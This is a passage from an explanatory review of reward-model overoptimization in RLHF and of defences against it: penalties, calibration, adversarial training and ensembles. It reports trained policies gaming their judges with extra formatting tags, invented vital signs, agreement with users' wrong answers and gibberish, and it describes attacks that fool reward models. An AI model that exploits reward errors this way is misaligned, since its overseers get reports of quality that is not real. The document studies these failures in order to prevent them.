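A small divergence can still allow a huge gain in proxy reward if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors are rare but less rare than any exponential law would make them. Suppose the reference policy produces an output with an error above t with probability t^−2. An error above a million then has a probability of 10^−12. Now move 0.1% of the policy's probability to outputs with errors near a million. The average proxy reward rises by about 1,000. Moving a share α of the probability to outputs with a total reference probability of q costs about

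α log(α/q)

which in this case is 0.001 × log(10⁹), or about 0.02 nats. The other 99.9% of outputs are as good as before, so the average quality hardly changes.

An even rarer error yields more proxy reward per unit of divergence. Moving 0.001% of the probability to outputs with errors near a billion adds about 10,000 to the proxy reward, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that for every heavy-tailed distribution, any proxy reward, and any allowed divergence, however small, some policy reaches that reward within that divergence. They call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

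Light-tailed errors prevent this failure. If the probability of an error above t were e^−t, giving 0.1% of the policy's outputs errors near a million would require a divergence of about 1,000 nats, roughly 50,000 times more than in the heavy-tailed case. Kwa and colleagues proved that with light tails, a limit on the divergence also limits the average proxy reward. If the errors are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

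Independence is a strict condition. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but its scores for middling ones, with a quality between −1 and 1, include errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, the highest scores come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive errors, so selecting for higher and higher scores can't raise the average quality above 1 in the limit.

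To find out whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama model with the reward model Starling 7B. The scores roughly followed a bell curve. Scores for 30,000 random strings were harder to classify and included one outlier. The best string from their gradient search had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the Llama model and raise its average reward by only 0.02, which is much less reward per nat than in the example above.

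Zhang and colleagues' gibberish, which outscored GPT-5 by 26 points, doesn't contradict this, because whether errors are heavy-tailed depends on how often the reference policy produces them, not on how high the highest score is. Even with heavy tails, training might not find the harmful policies, since many other policies also score highly. Kwa and colleagues conclude that dependence between errors and quality probably explains the overoptimization others have observed, and that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

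### A penalty that charges more for rare outputs

The KL divergence is so forgiving of rare errors because it counts only the logarithm of how much more probable an output has become. In the example with errors near a million, the policy made those outputs a billion times as probable, and the logarithm of a billion is only about 21. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence uses the factor itself:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[(π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²]

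The chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative change in probability over the reference policy's outputs. Moving a share α of the policy's probability to outputs with reference probability q makes this divergence about α²/q. If α is 0.001 and q is 10⁻¹², it is about a million, while the KL divergence is about 0.02 nats.

If the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of σ under the reference policy, the χ² divergence also limits how much the average error can change under a new policy, to at most σ√χ². The change equals the average, under the reference policy, of (π/π_ref − 1) times the error's deviation from its mean. These two factors have standard deviations √χ² and σ, so the bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Wahi's bound for KL divergence used the full range of the errors, which a single badly overrated output can make very large, whereas the χ² bound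 needs only a finite standard deviation. A tail of t^−2 is just too heavy to meet that condition, but a tail of t^−3 meets it and is still heavy enough for catastrophic Goodhart under a KL limit.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) applies this idea to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper shows that DPO's KL term is too weak to prevent overfitting and replaces it with a χ² version by changing one line of the method. The resulting guarantee requires the comparisons to cover only the good policy one hopes to match, not every policy training might reach. The method is pessimistic, in that its penalty grows quickly for responses about which the data contain little information.

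### What the reference policy already gets wrong

A developer wants to keep the policy close to people who can be trusted, but the reference policy only imitates them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyses an imitator that uses Bayes' rule and is therefore uncertain about what the trusted person would do in unfamiliar situations. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability to an action the person would never take. A policy that always takes this action diverges from the imitator by log 100, or about 4.6 nats, but its divergence from the actual person would be infinite. The paper compares the penalty for diverging from the imitator to the instruction "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do", whereas the developer wants "Don't do anything I might never do".

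Its remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which with high probability gives each action no more probability than the trusted person would. A penalty based on this imitator is therefore at least as strict as one based on the person. The imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the system asks for help. However, people may have to keep supervising the system, and there may be no policy close enough to the imitator to satisfy the limit.

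Staying close to a reference policy can also preserve its mistakes. When two responses get the same proxy reward, the optimal policy under a KL penalty produces them in the same ratio as the reference policy does, even if one is correct and the other exploits the reward model. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a KL penalty limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction. The penalty guarantees a low rate of exploits only if the reference policy's own rate is low and the divergence stays small.

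*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case in which penalizing the policy for moving away from the base model lowered accuracy. The policy learned from an automatic checker that accepted both correct answers and one kind of wrong answer. In one setting, training without a penalty made these wrong answers rarer than in the base model. Raising the penalty's weight, β, to 0.3 brought back the base model's mixture of correct and wrong answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. A penalty can help in other settings, where training without one made the wrong answers more common.

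### Curves measured in √KL

Gao and colleagues made the standard measurements of overoptimization in 2022, with models from the GPT-3 series. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 comparisons, the proxies had 3 million to 3 billion, and the policy had 1.2 billion. With d = √KL, the gold score R closely followed two curves:

Best-of-N: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

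The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Its form, fitted to data with N up to 1,000, correctly predicted the scores up to N = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, one value of a worked for every size of reward model, so only b, which controls the decline, depended on size. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller policy but peaked at almost the same divergence.

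Reinforcement learning diverged much further from the reference policy than best-of-N did for the same improvement. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour. A divergence that is safe for one method is therefore not necessarily safe for another.

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with different KL penalties. The gold score at a given divergence was the same for every penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping training earlier. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Their algorithm also limited how far each update could move the policy from its recent version, and this limit seemed to lead to less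 overoptimization than the KL penalty did.

If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would always raise the gold score by a fixed fraction of the increase in the proxy. In these curves the gold score fell instead, so the errors must have been of another kind, which agrees with Kwa and colleagues' conclusion.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. These methods don't train a separate reward model, so removing that model doesn't remove overoptimization. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an attempt to stop an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy from exploiting a judge built on a 14-billion-parameter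 Qwen model. The researchers tried four KL weights from 0.001 to 0.1, as well as no penalty. According to a larger judge, the policies exploited the smaller one about equally in all five cases.

### A robot arm that leaves the drawer shut

Bakshi and Bose studied a planner rather than a language model, so they could measure the true reward exactly. Their simulated robots start from a cloned policy, trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At each moment, the planner makes 256 noisy copies of the cloned policy's plan for the next 20 steps. A reward model trained on comparisons scores the copies, and the planner weights each one in proportion to e^(score/λ). It then carries out the first action of the weighted average. These weights define the best policy under a KL penalty with β = λ, restricted to the 256 plans. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes best-of-N. The planner predicts the results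 of each plan with the simulator itself, so the reward model is the only learned part of its forecast.

The table gives average true returns in three tasks, with successful runs in brackets. Crowd workers made 2,000 comparisons for the HalfCheetah task, in which a two-legged robot runs. For the drawer task, either a program labelled 500 comparisons or one of the researchers labelled 300. A gentle search uses λ = 3 and a hard one uses λ = 0.01.

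| | HalfCheetah | Drawer, program's labels | Drawer, human labels | Sliding a plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no search | 412 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |
| Gentle search, learned reward | 480 | 707 (18/20) | 851 (20/20) | 950 (20/20) |
| Hard search, learned reward | 262 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
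| Calibrated search, learned reward | 357 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

With the true reward, a hard search beat the cloned policy in all three tasks. With a learned reward, it did worse than the cloned policy in all three. When the reward was learned from human labels, its return was 76% lower and the drawer never opened. Yet the reward models were 75% to 97% accurate on held-out comparisons, and the one trained on human labels was the most accurate. Best-of-N had the same problem with a reward model trained on 500 comparisons, where choosing the best of 16 actions was worse than taking a single noisy action. Training on 2,000 comparisons made it better at every N tested.

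The human labels failed because the person couldn't decide 55 of the 300 pairs. The planner chooses among plans that differ only slightly, so it depends on these close comparisons. With the true order for every pair, the hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It also did so with 55 random pairs removed. Without the 55 undecided pairs, the drawer stayed shut even when all the remaining pairs were in the true order. The robot typically pulled about 10 centimetres in front of the handle.

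Accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor guide to how well a reward model scored the planner's plans, because the comparisons used different plans. The reward model trained on the program's 500 drawer labels was right on 88% of held-out comparisons, but its scores for the planner's own 256 plans correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns. A reward model for Hopper, a one-legged robot, did badly on its labelled data but much better on the planner's plans, with a correlation of 0.66. When Bakshi and Bose used the correlations for the planner's plans in the formula for small changes, it predicted the first effect of searching to within 6% in 11 of 13 settings.

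They also worked out when a planner should stop. If the errors on its plans have a standard deviation of σ, the gain it can be sure of is the predicted gain minus σ√χ². Weights that rise in a straight line with the score, and are zero below a cutoff, make this guaranteed gain as large as possible when

λ√χ² = σ

If σ is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no search guarantees any gain, and the planner should weight all plans equally.

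The planner doesn't know σ, so someone has to rank 100 pairs of its own plans. If the reward model agrees with a share c of these rankings, the estimated correlation is sin(π(c − ½)). Agreement on 75% of pairs gives a correlation of 0.71, and agreement on half gives zero, which means no search. This calibrated rule succeeded in every run with the drawer and the plate, and it did no searching with the human-labelled reward model. But it still scored below the cloned policy in every column of the table. It improved on the cloned policy with Hopper, but the rule mainly prevents damage, and it lost some of the gain in a window-opening task where searching helped.

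The χ² weights were not enough on their own. At λ = 0.01 without calibration, the arm opened the drawer in none of 10 runs using the reward model trained on human labels. At equal distances from the starting plans, χ² and ordinary weights gave similar true returns, so the χ² weights helped mainly by keeping plans closer to where they started. The calibration also relied on rankings by true return, which wouldn't be available for a real robot. When the person whose labels had trained the reward model ranked the 100 pairs instead, the arm opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs, though correcting for the many ties raised this to 10. These are small reward models in simulated tasks, and the researchers supplied all the human labels for the arm.

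### Favouring flat peaks

Instead of limiting distance, one can steer training toward regions where the reward model is likely to be right. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the assumption that true quality changes gradually between similar responses. If two similar responses get very different proxy rewards, at least one of the rewards must then be wrong. A sharp peak is therefore suspicious, and a flat one less so. Their method, gradient regularization, maximizes

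J(φ) − γ ‖∇J(φ)‖²

where J is the policy's average proxy reward, φ its weights, and γ the strength of the penalty. A large gradient means that a small change to the weights would change the reward a lot. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the program computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, and computes it again. This raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one experiment, which hardly matters when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

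Jittering images and gradient regularization both favour flat peaks, but jitter changes the image, while gradient regularization considers changes to the policy's weights. Ackermann and colleagues prove a link between flat regions of the weights and accurate rewards, but only for continuous actions with Gaussian noise. Text is discrete, so the proof does not cover it.

In a test with general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses beat reference answers 26% of the time before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised this to 44% without a penalty, 53% with a KL penalty, and 59% with gradient regularization. The differences were smaller for models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but the order was the same. GPT-4.1 Nano provided both the training comparisons and the final verdicts, so this test can't reveal errors in GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences.

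The researchers also trained models on school mathematics problems. The reward came either from a fixed rule that checked the answer and its format, or from a small language model acting as judge. The table shows the percentage of new problems solved.

| | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
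| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Policies trained against the judge without a penalty learned to get undeservedly high scores by writing extra brackets and made-up formatting tags. Their gradients grew as this began.

Ackermann and colleagues also studied reference resets, the periodic updates of the reference model that He and colleagues use. In theory, resets only weaken the penalty, but in practice no choice of the penalty weight β matched them. When a 1-billion-parameter model learned to summarize posts, its summaries beat the reference summaries 62% of the time with an ordinary KL penalty and 78% with resets. Two of three other models also improved by 8 to 16 percentage points, and the third stayed about the same. Their explanation is that the gradient rises after each reset and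 falls again once the reward levels off, leaving the policy in a flatter region where the reward model is more accurate on its outputs. The next round then starts from that region.

A reward model can be wrong even where its reward is flat, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge, though they know of no example. Tiwari and colleagues' policy, which earned perfect scores by merely announcing a solution, looks like one. When every response gets the maximum score, the gradient is zero, so gradient regularization would not push the policy out of that region.

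### Where the KL penalty earns its place

The mathematics results also show how much the KL penalty can help. With the exploitable judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 56% of new problems when trained with the penalty and 2% when trained without it. With the fixed rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's solve rate by 8 percentage points and had little effect on the larger model's. Some developers' choices fit this pattern. Ackermann and colleagues cite the teams behind the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo, which dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, and the team behind Kimi, which kept it to make training more stable.

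The penalty is also easy to apply because it needs only the probabilities that the reference policy gives to the sampled responses. It doesn't require extra labels, a second reward model or an estimate of the reward model's errors. Gradient regularization doesn't need those probabilities, but a developer still has to choose its strength, and the calibrated planner needs someone to rank its plans.

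Experiments with image generators give similar evidence for a moderate penalty. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 against two proxy rewards, one for writing the requested text legibly and one for drawing the right objects in the right numbers and places. They scored the images with HPSv3, a preference model not used in training, and measured how much images for the same prompt differed. Their method, GARDO, combines its selective penalty and reference resets with a reward for variety among good images.

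| | Text: proxy | Text: HPSv3 | Text: variety | Objects: proxy | Objects: HPSv3 | Objects: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

Without a penalty, HPSv3 scores and variety fell in both tasks. The ordinary KL penalty kept variety almost unchanged and raised the HPSv3 score slightly above its starting point, but it reduced the gain in proxy reward. GARDO's selective penalty restored that gain, but in the task with objects its HPSv3 score ended below both the original model's score and the score with the ordinary penalty. Selective penalties therefore allow more optimization than a uniform penalty but give somewhat less protection.

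He and colleagues also tested how much a penalty limits the learning of new abilities. They trained the generator to draw between one and nine objects, then asked for ten. The original model got this right 1% of the time. Training raised its accuracy to 9% with β = 0.04, to 27% with β = 0.01, and to 28% with no penalty. The weak penalty barely reduced the improvement, while the one four times as strong prevented most of it. GARDO reached 38%.

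A generator can also stay close to its starting point without a KL penalty if training changes only part of it. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) trains only 5 of a diffusion model's 20 denoising steps at first and adds more in stages. During training, it also drops unpromising images before they are finished and makes several versions of promising ones. Training any 5 steps instead of all 20 gave more varied images at a similar reward.

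In one test, Neupane and colleagues rewarded the model only for generating a bedroom with a TV stand facing the bed. Furniture overlapped in 54% of cases before training. At the same level of reward, it overlapped in 63% of cases with DDPO, the method from Black and colleagues, and in 59% with iADD. So iADD increased overlap, which the reward didn't cover, but less than DDPO did. In a blind test of images for 30 prompts, 40 people chose iADD's images more often than DDPO's. Neupane and colleagues didn't compare iADD with a KL penalty, so their results don't show which protects better against such side effects.

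### Checking the score where the policy will go

All these methods leave the reward model as it is. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) keep the KL penalty and ask which outputs an expert should check before optimization begins. Experts usually check a sample of the current model's outputs. If the reward model overrates something that appears in one output in a thousand, a small sample will probably miss it, and the optimized policy may then produce it all the time.

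Their method, envelope sampling, draws outputs that some optimized policy might produce. It considers every corrected reward f that is reasonably close to the current one, and the policy π_f that would result from optimizing f. It then samples outputs with probability

ρ(y) ∝ max_f π_f(y)

In practice, one can optimize a trial policy against the uncorrected reward, sample from it, and keep rarer outputs more often than common ones. Dandapanthula and colleagues proved that this choice gives the best worst-case coverage of the policies that might result. In a simple case they analyse, K equally likely bad outputs make up a share ε of the original model's outputs. Finding them all takes on the order of K log K labels with envelope sampling and 1/ε times as many with ordinary sampling.

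One test of the method used a 4-billion-parameter model that writes medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. A language model judged how complete the notes were, and it overrated notes with invented vital signs such as blood pressure. A stronger model, GPT-5.6, stood in for the expert and scored eight notes, and another version of it rewrote the judge's instructions based on those scores. When the eight notes came from the original model, training against the corrected judge raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they came from the envelope, the share fell to 1.0%. The overall quality rating, which started at 0.651, fell to 0.563 with notes from the original model and rose only slightly, to 0.658, with notes from the envelope.

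A second test used quiz questions for which the user had already suggested a wrong answer. Before optimization, the model agreed with the user only 3.1% of the time, but the judge rewarded agreement, and optimizing against it raised the error rate to 37.7%. With 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, the error rate stayed above 33%, but with the same number on envelope samples it fell to 2.1%. The correction replaced the judge's score with the correct score for each labelled answer, and there were only 116 possible answers. With open-ended text, nobody can label every bad answer, so the result depends on whether the reward model generalizes correctly from the few that an expert has checked.

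## Can a reward model be trained so that its highest-scoring outputs are good?

Training an image classifier on misleading images can largely fix its peaks, so that its highest-scoring images show recognizable objects even when the search uses almost no prior. Similar training makes reward models harder to exploit, but the studies so far don't show that it makes their highest-scoring outputs good.

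### Training on the worst nearby image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. Ordinary training leaves many of them, because it lowers the loss on the training images without checking the images around them. Adversarial training looks for the most damaging change to each training image and then trains on the altered image:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L_θ(x + δ, y) ]

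Here x is an image, y its label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and δ a change to the pixels. The length ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, can be at most ε.

The program first solves the inner problem by using gradient ascent on the pixels to raise the loss. Whenever a step takes the image further than ε from the original, the program pulls it back within that distance. After a few steps, it updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used seven steps and an ε of 3 for ImageNet photographs. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph has 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1, so an ε of 3 allows a typical change of less than 1% of the range in each value.

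The inner search is activation maximization, except that it maximizes the loss and limits the distance from the original image instead of using an image prior. The resulting images become training data, as in ReQueST, but they need no new labels, on the assumption that an image so close to a photograph of a dog still shows a dog.

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) describes adversarial training as a prior on what the network learns. The network can't rely on patterns too faint for people to see, because the inner search would erase or reverse them. Unlike an image prior, which constrains the activation maximization search, adversarial training changes the function being searched.

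### What robust classifiers score highest

Engstrom and colleagues maximized single activations in the layer just before the class scores, starting from photographs or noise and without a penalty. With an ordinary network, the results looked meaningless and often resembled the starting image. The same recognizable feature appeared from different starting points when they used a robust classifier. That feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most, so it was not an artifact of the search.

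Santurkar and colleagues maximized class scores. In one test they started from photographs and allowed changes of up to 300, where the greatest possible distance between two such images is 388. The results still resembled the target class, although this limit is about a hundred times the ε used to train such classifiers. To make varied images from scratch, they started from random blurs with the typical colours and coarse layout of a class and limited the change to 40. The starting blur and the limit act as a prior, but a much weaker one than a generator.

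These images did better than those of BigGAN, a leading generator at the time, on one standard measure of quality and much worse on another. Their Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently, was 259 against BigGAN's 233. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, was 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues suggest that images that maximize one classifier's score also tend to make other classifiers confident, and if so, the Inception Score overstates the quality of these images.

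The robust classifier labeled only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so a network's highest-scoring inputs can be recognizable even when the network is not very accurate. Accurate networks can also give their highest scores to noise.

Adversarial training also leaves some shortcuts in place. One robust classifier, trained to tell horses from zebras, seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, so maximizing its "horse" score did not turn a zebra into a horse as intended. A blue sky covers much of a picture, so no faint change can remove it. A reward model that favours long or confident answers has a similar problem, because these features are obvious and often accompany good answers.

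A robust scorer can be combined with a generative prior. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that steering a diffusion model with a robust classifier produced better images than steering it with an ordinary one.

### Images that change people's minds too

If a robust classifier responds to images roughly as people do, an image altered to mislead it should also mislead people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* with four versions of the classifier ResNet50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at an ε of 1, 3 or 10. They used each version to alter photographs of animals by a distance of up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random changes of size 30 don't affect what people see. Online participants saw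 each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

Changes designed with the ordinary classifier had almost no effect on people. With the classifier trained at an ε of 3, changes of size 30 led people to reject the original category about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, had no such effect. The more strongly trained classifier, at an ε of 10, disrupted people's judgements less than the ε of 3 version for a given size of change.

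The match with people is incomplete. Changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's judgements as much as the classifier's. Gaziv and colleagues also don't claim that their classifiers find every small change that would alter a person's judgement.

The participants may not have made mistakes. If an altered photograph of a dog looks like a bird to most people, "bird" may be the right answer. A similar result for a reward model would be good, because an optimizer could raise the score only by making changes that people also see as improvements. There would still be a problem if people's first impressions were wrong.

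### Finding answers that one reward model overrates

Text has no safe equivalent of ε. Adding the word "not" changes a single token but can reverse an answer, so a developer can't assume that similar answers are equally good. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model to suggest which answers are bad. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write answers that the target model R₁ likes and the second model R₂ dislikes. The policy's reward is

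R₁(x, y) − λ R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

where T(x) is R₁'s average score for ordinary answers to the prompt x. Answers below this threshold earn a lower reward. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so a one-point drop in R₂ counts as much as a rise of 8 to 12 points in R₁. The search therefore looks for answers that R₁ rates above average and R₂ rates as terrible, and these need not be R₁'s highest-scoring answers.

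The method worked on three leading reward models. Four people compared the answers it produced with ordinary ones that the reward model had scored lower. They preferred the ordinary answer in 100% of cases for a Skywork model, 83% for Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% for Nemotron 340B. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron 70B to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation.

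Bukharin and colleagues then paired each overrated answer with a better-than-average ordinary one, marked the ordinary answer as the winner, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. They retrained the reward model from scratch and repeated the search. After two rounds, the search no longer found overrated answers.

In RLHF with real data, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps with the retrained reward model as with an ordinary one. In a test with a simulated true reward, peak quality rose only slightly, so the main gain was a later and milder decline. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The whole process took about three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF.

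The search stopped working, but that is weaker evidence than it seems. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained a classifier on fooling images, it mostly learned to recognize their style. Adv-RM may have a similar problem. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting to examples that are too alike. Adv-RM also searches only text that a language model would naturally write, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so it would probably miss the scrambled tokens that outscored GPT-5.

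### Does one defence protect against other attacks?

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compares several kinds of adversarial training on a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Three of the attacks edited a rejected answer up to 512 times, trying to make it outscore the preferred one. One added typing errors and shuffled words, another swapped tokens using gradients, and the third used plausible words proposed by a language model. A fourth attack put an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeded if the score rose. The table shows success rates in percent.

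| Training | Typing errors | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible words | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| On typing errors | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| On gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| On altered embeddings | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| On unrelated sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| On all four | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

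Each kind of training helped most against its own attack. Altering the embeddings, the closest counterpart to the method that worked for images, gave little protection. Even the combined training hardly reduced the success of the plausible-word attack, though the attack then needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. Some of these successes may not be errors, because dozens of sensible word changes might have improved a rejected answer, and the test can't distinguish those cases.

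The combined training also helped modestly in RLHF. An AI judge compared 8-billion-parameter policies trained against the robust and ordinary reward models. At a KL weight of 0.02, it preferred the policy from the medium-strength robust model 46% of the time and the policy from the ordinary model 40% of the time. The robust model's policy also stayed closer to the reference policy.

*HARVE* (2026) repairs a reward model without retraining it. The model's last step computes a weighted sum of its internal activations. The method compares good answers with ones that exploit known weaknesses, finds the directions in which their activations differ, and removes those directions from the weights. It made eight reward models more robust and outperformed fine-tuning, while preserving their general ability. But it needs examples of each weakness, so someone has to find the weakness first.

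### Why shared errors survive an ensemble

A developer can also combine several reward models, hoping that their errors will cancel out. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 25 reward models for each task and model size. The researchers pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds.

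The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons but scored optimized outputs differently. On summaries and dialogue, two reward models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different answers out of 16 more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining gave more similar scores, so they were more likely to share mistakes.

Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of five reward models by taking their mean, their median, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalizes disagreement. Since a reward model's zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt, they first added a small penalty during training that pulled the scores toward a common zero. The ensembles withstood optimization better than single models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining did best.

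Some failures remained in every ensemble. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Policies trained for helpfulness overused stock answer formats. These failures probably remained because all members learned from the same data. If longer summaries usually won the comparisons, a new random seed won't stop a model from learning to reward length.

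One can write the score of reward model i as

r_i(y) = r\*(y) + b(y) + e_i(y)

where r\* is the true reward, b an error that all the models share, and e_i an error specific to model i. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the typical size of e from 1 to about 0.45 but leaves b unchanged. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved that if the errors are unbiased, optimizing against a growing ensemble approaches the result of optimizing the true reward. If the models share errors, the exploitation persists.

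Even a small error shared by every model can greatly distort the policy. If every model overrates one answer by 0.5 and β is 0.1, the best policy makes that answer e^(0.5/0.1), or about 150, times as probable relative to other answers as it should be. Adv-RM also misses shared errors, because it finds only answers that the second reward model scores low.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on "squiggles"

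In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, disagreed about whether training can remove such flaws. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024) quotes the exchange. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns, meaning special inputs on which the network departs from the intended labels. He doubted that, by the time people were trying to build human-level AI, anyone would have a competitive training method that left no squiggles a powerful intelligence could find. He thought no realistic increase in computing power would be enough to change this.

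Christiano thought that classifying every slightly altered image correctly simply takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly. He expected adversarial training to work with enough of both.

An experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, which Davis describes, shows why high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a reward model's highest-scoring outputs are good. A network learned to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After training on a million examples, it made no errors on 10 million test points. But its boundary, which should have run between the spheres, was misplaced along most of its axes, so the network still misclassified some points on each sphere. An optimizer can search for these points, though random tests almost never hit them.

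Davis, who claims no expertise, sees the study by Gaziv and colleagues as a clue that training can remove the squiggles. If an attack on the classifier also changes what people see, the classifier's boundaries must lie close to people's. Davis adds that adversarial training generally needs larger networks, as Christiano expected.

The vision results count against the idea that gradient descent always leaves peaks that make no sense to people. They are weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's main claim, which concerns what a very capable optimizer could find, because the searches used gradients, stayed within a fixed distance of a starting image, and targeted categories on which people readily agree. Results for reward models are worse. Defences against one attack work poorly against others, and a top-ranked reward model still scores gibberish above GPT-5's answers.

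### Who labels the strange inputs?

A commenter on Davis's essay objected that adversarial training needs correct labels, which the distance limit provides for images. No similar rule determines how good an unfamiliar plan or situation is, so people would have to judge a huge number of strange cases. That would be slow and expensive, and their judgements might be wrong. The commenter cited the same study as Davis but drew a different conclusion, that if small changes to a picture can redirect what people see, an optimizer might find similar weaknesses in their judgement of what is good.

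AI judges don't clearly solve this problem. In the pairs for Llama-Nemotron 70B, people preferred the ordinary answer to Adv-RM's 83% of the time, but Llama 405B, a much larger language model, consistently preferred the ordinary answer in only 24% of them. Bukharin and colleagues warn that such judges may be fooled too.

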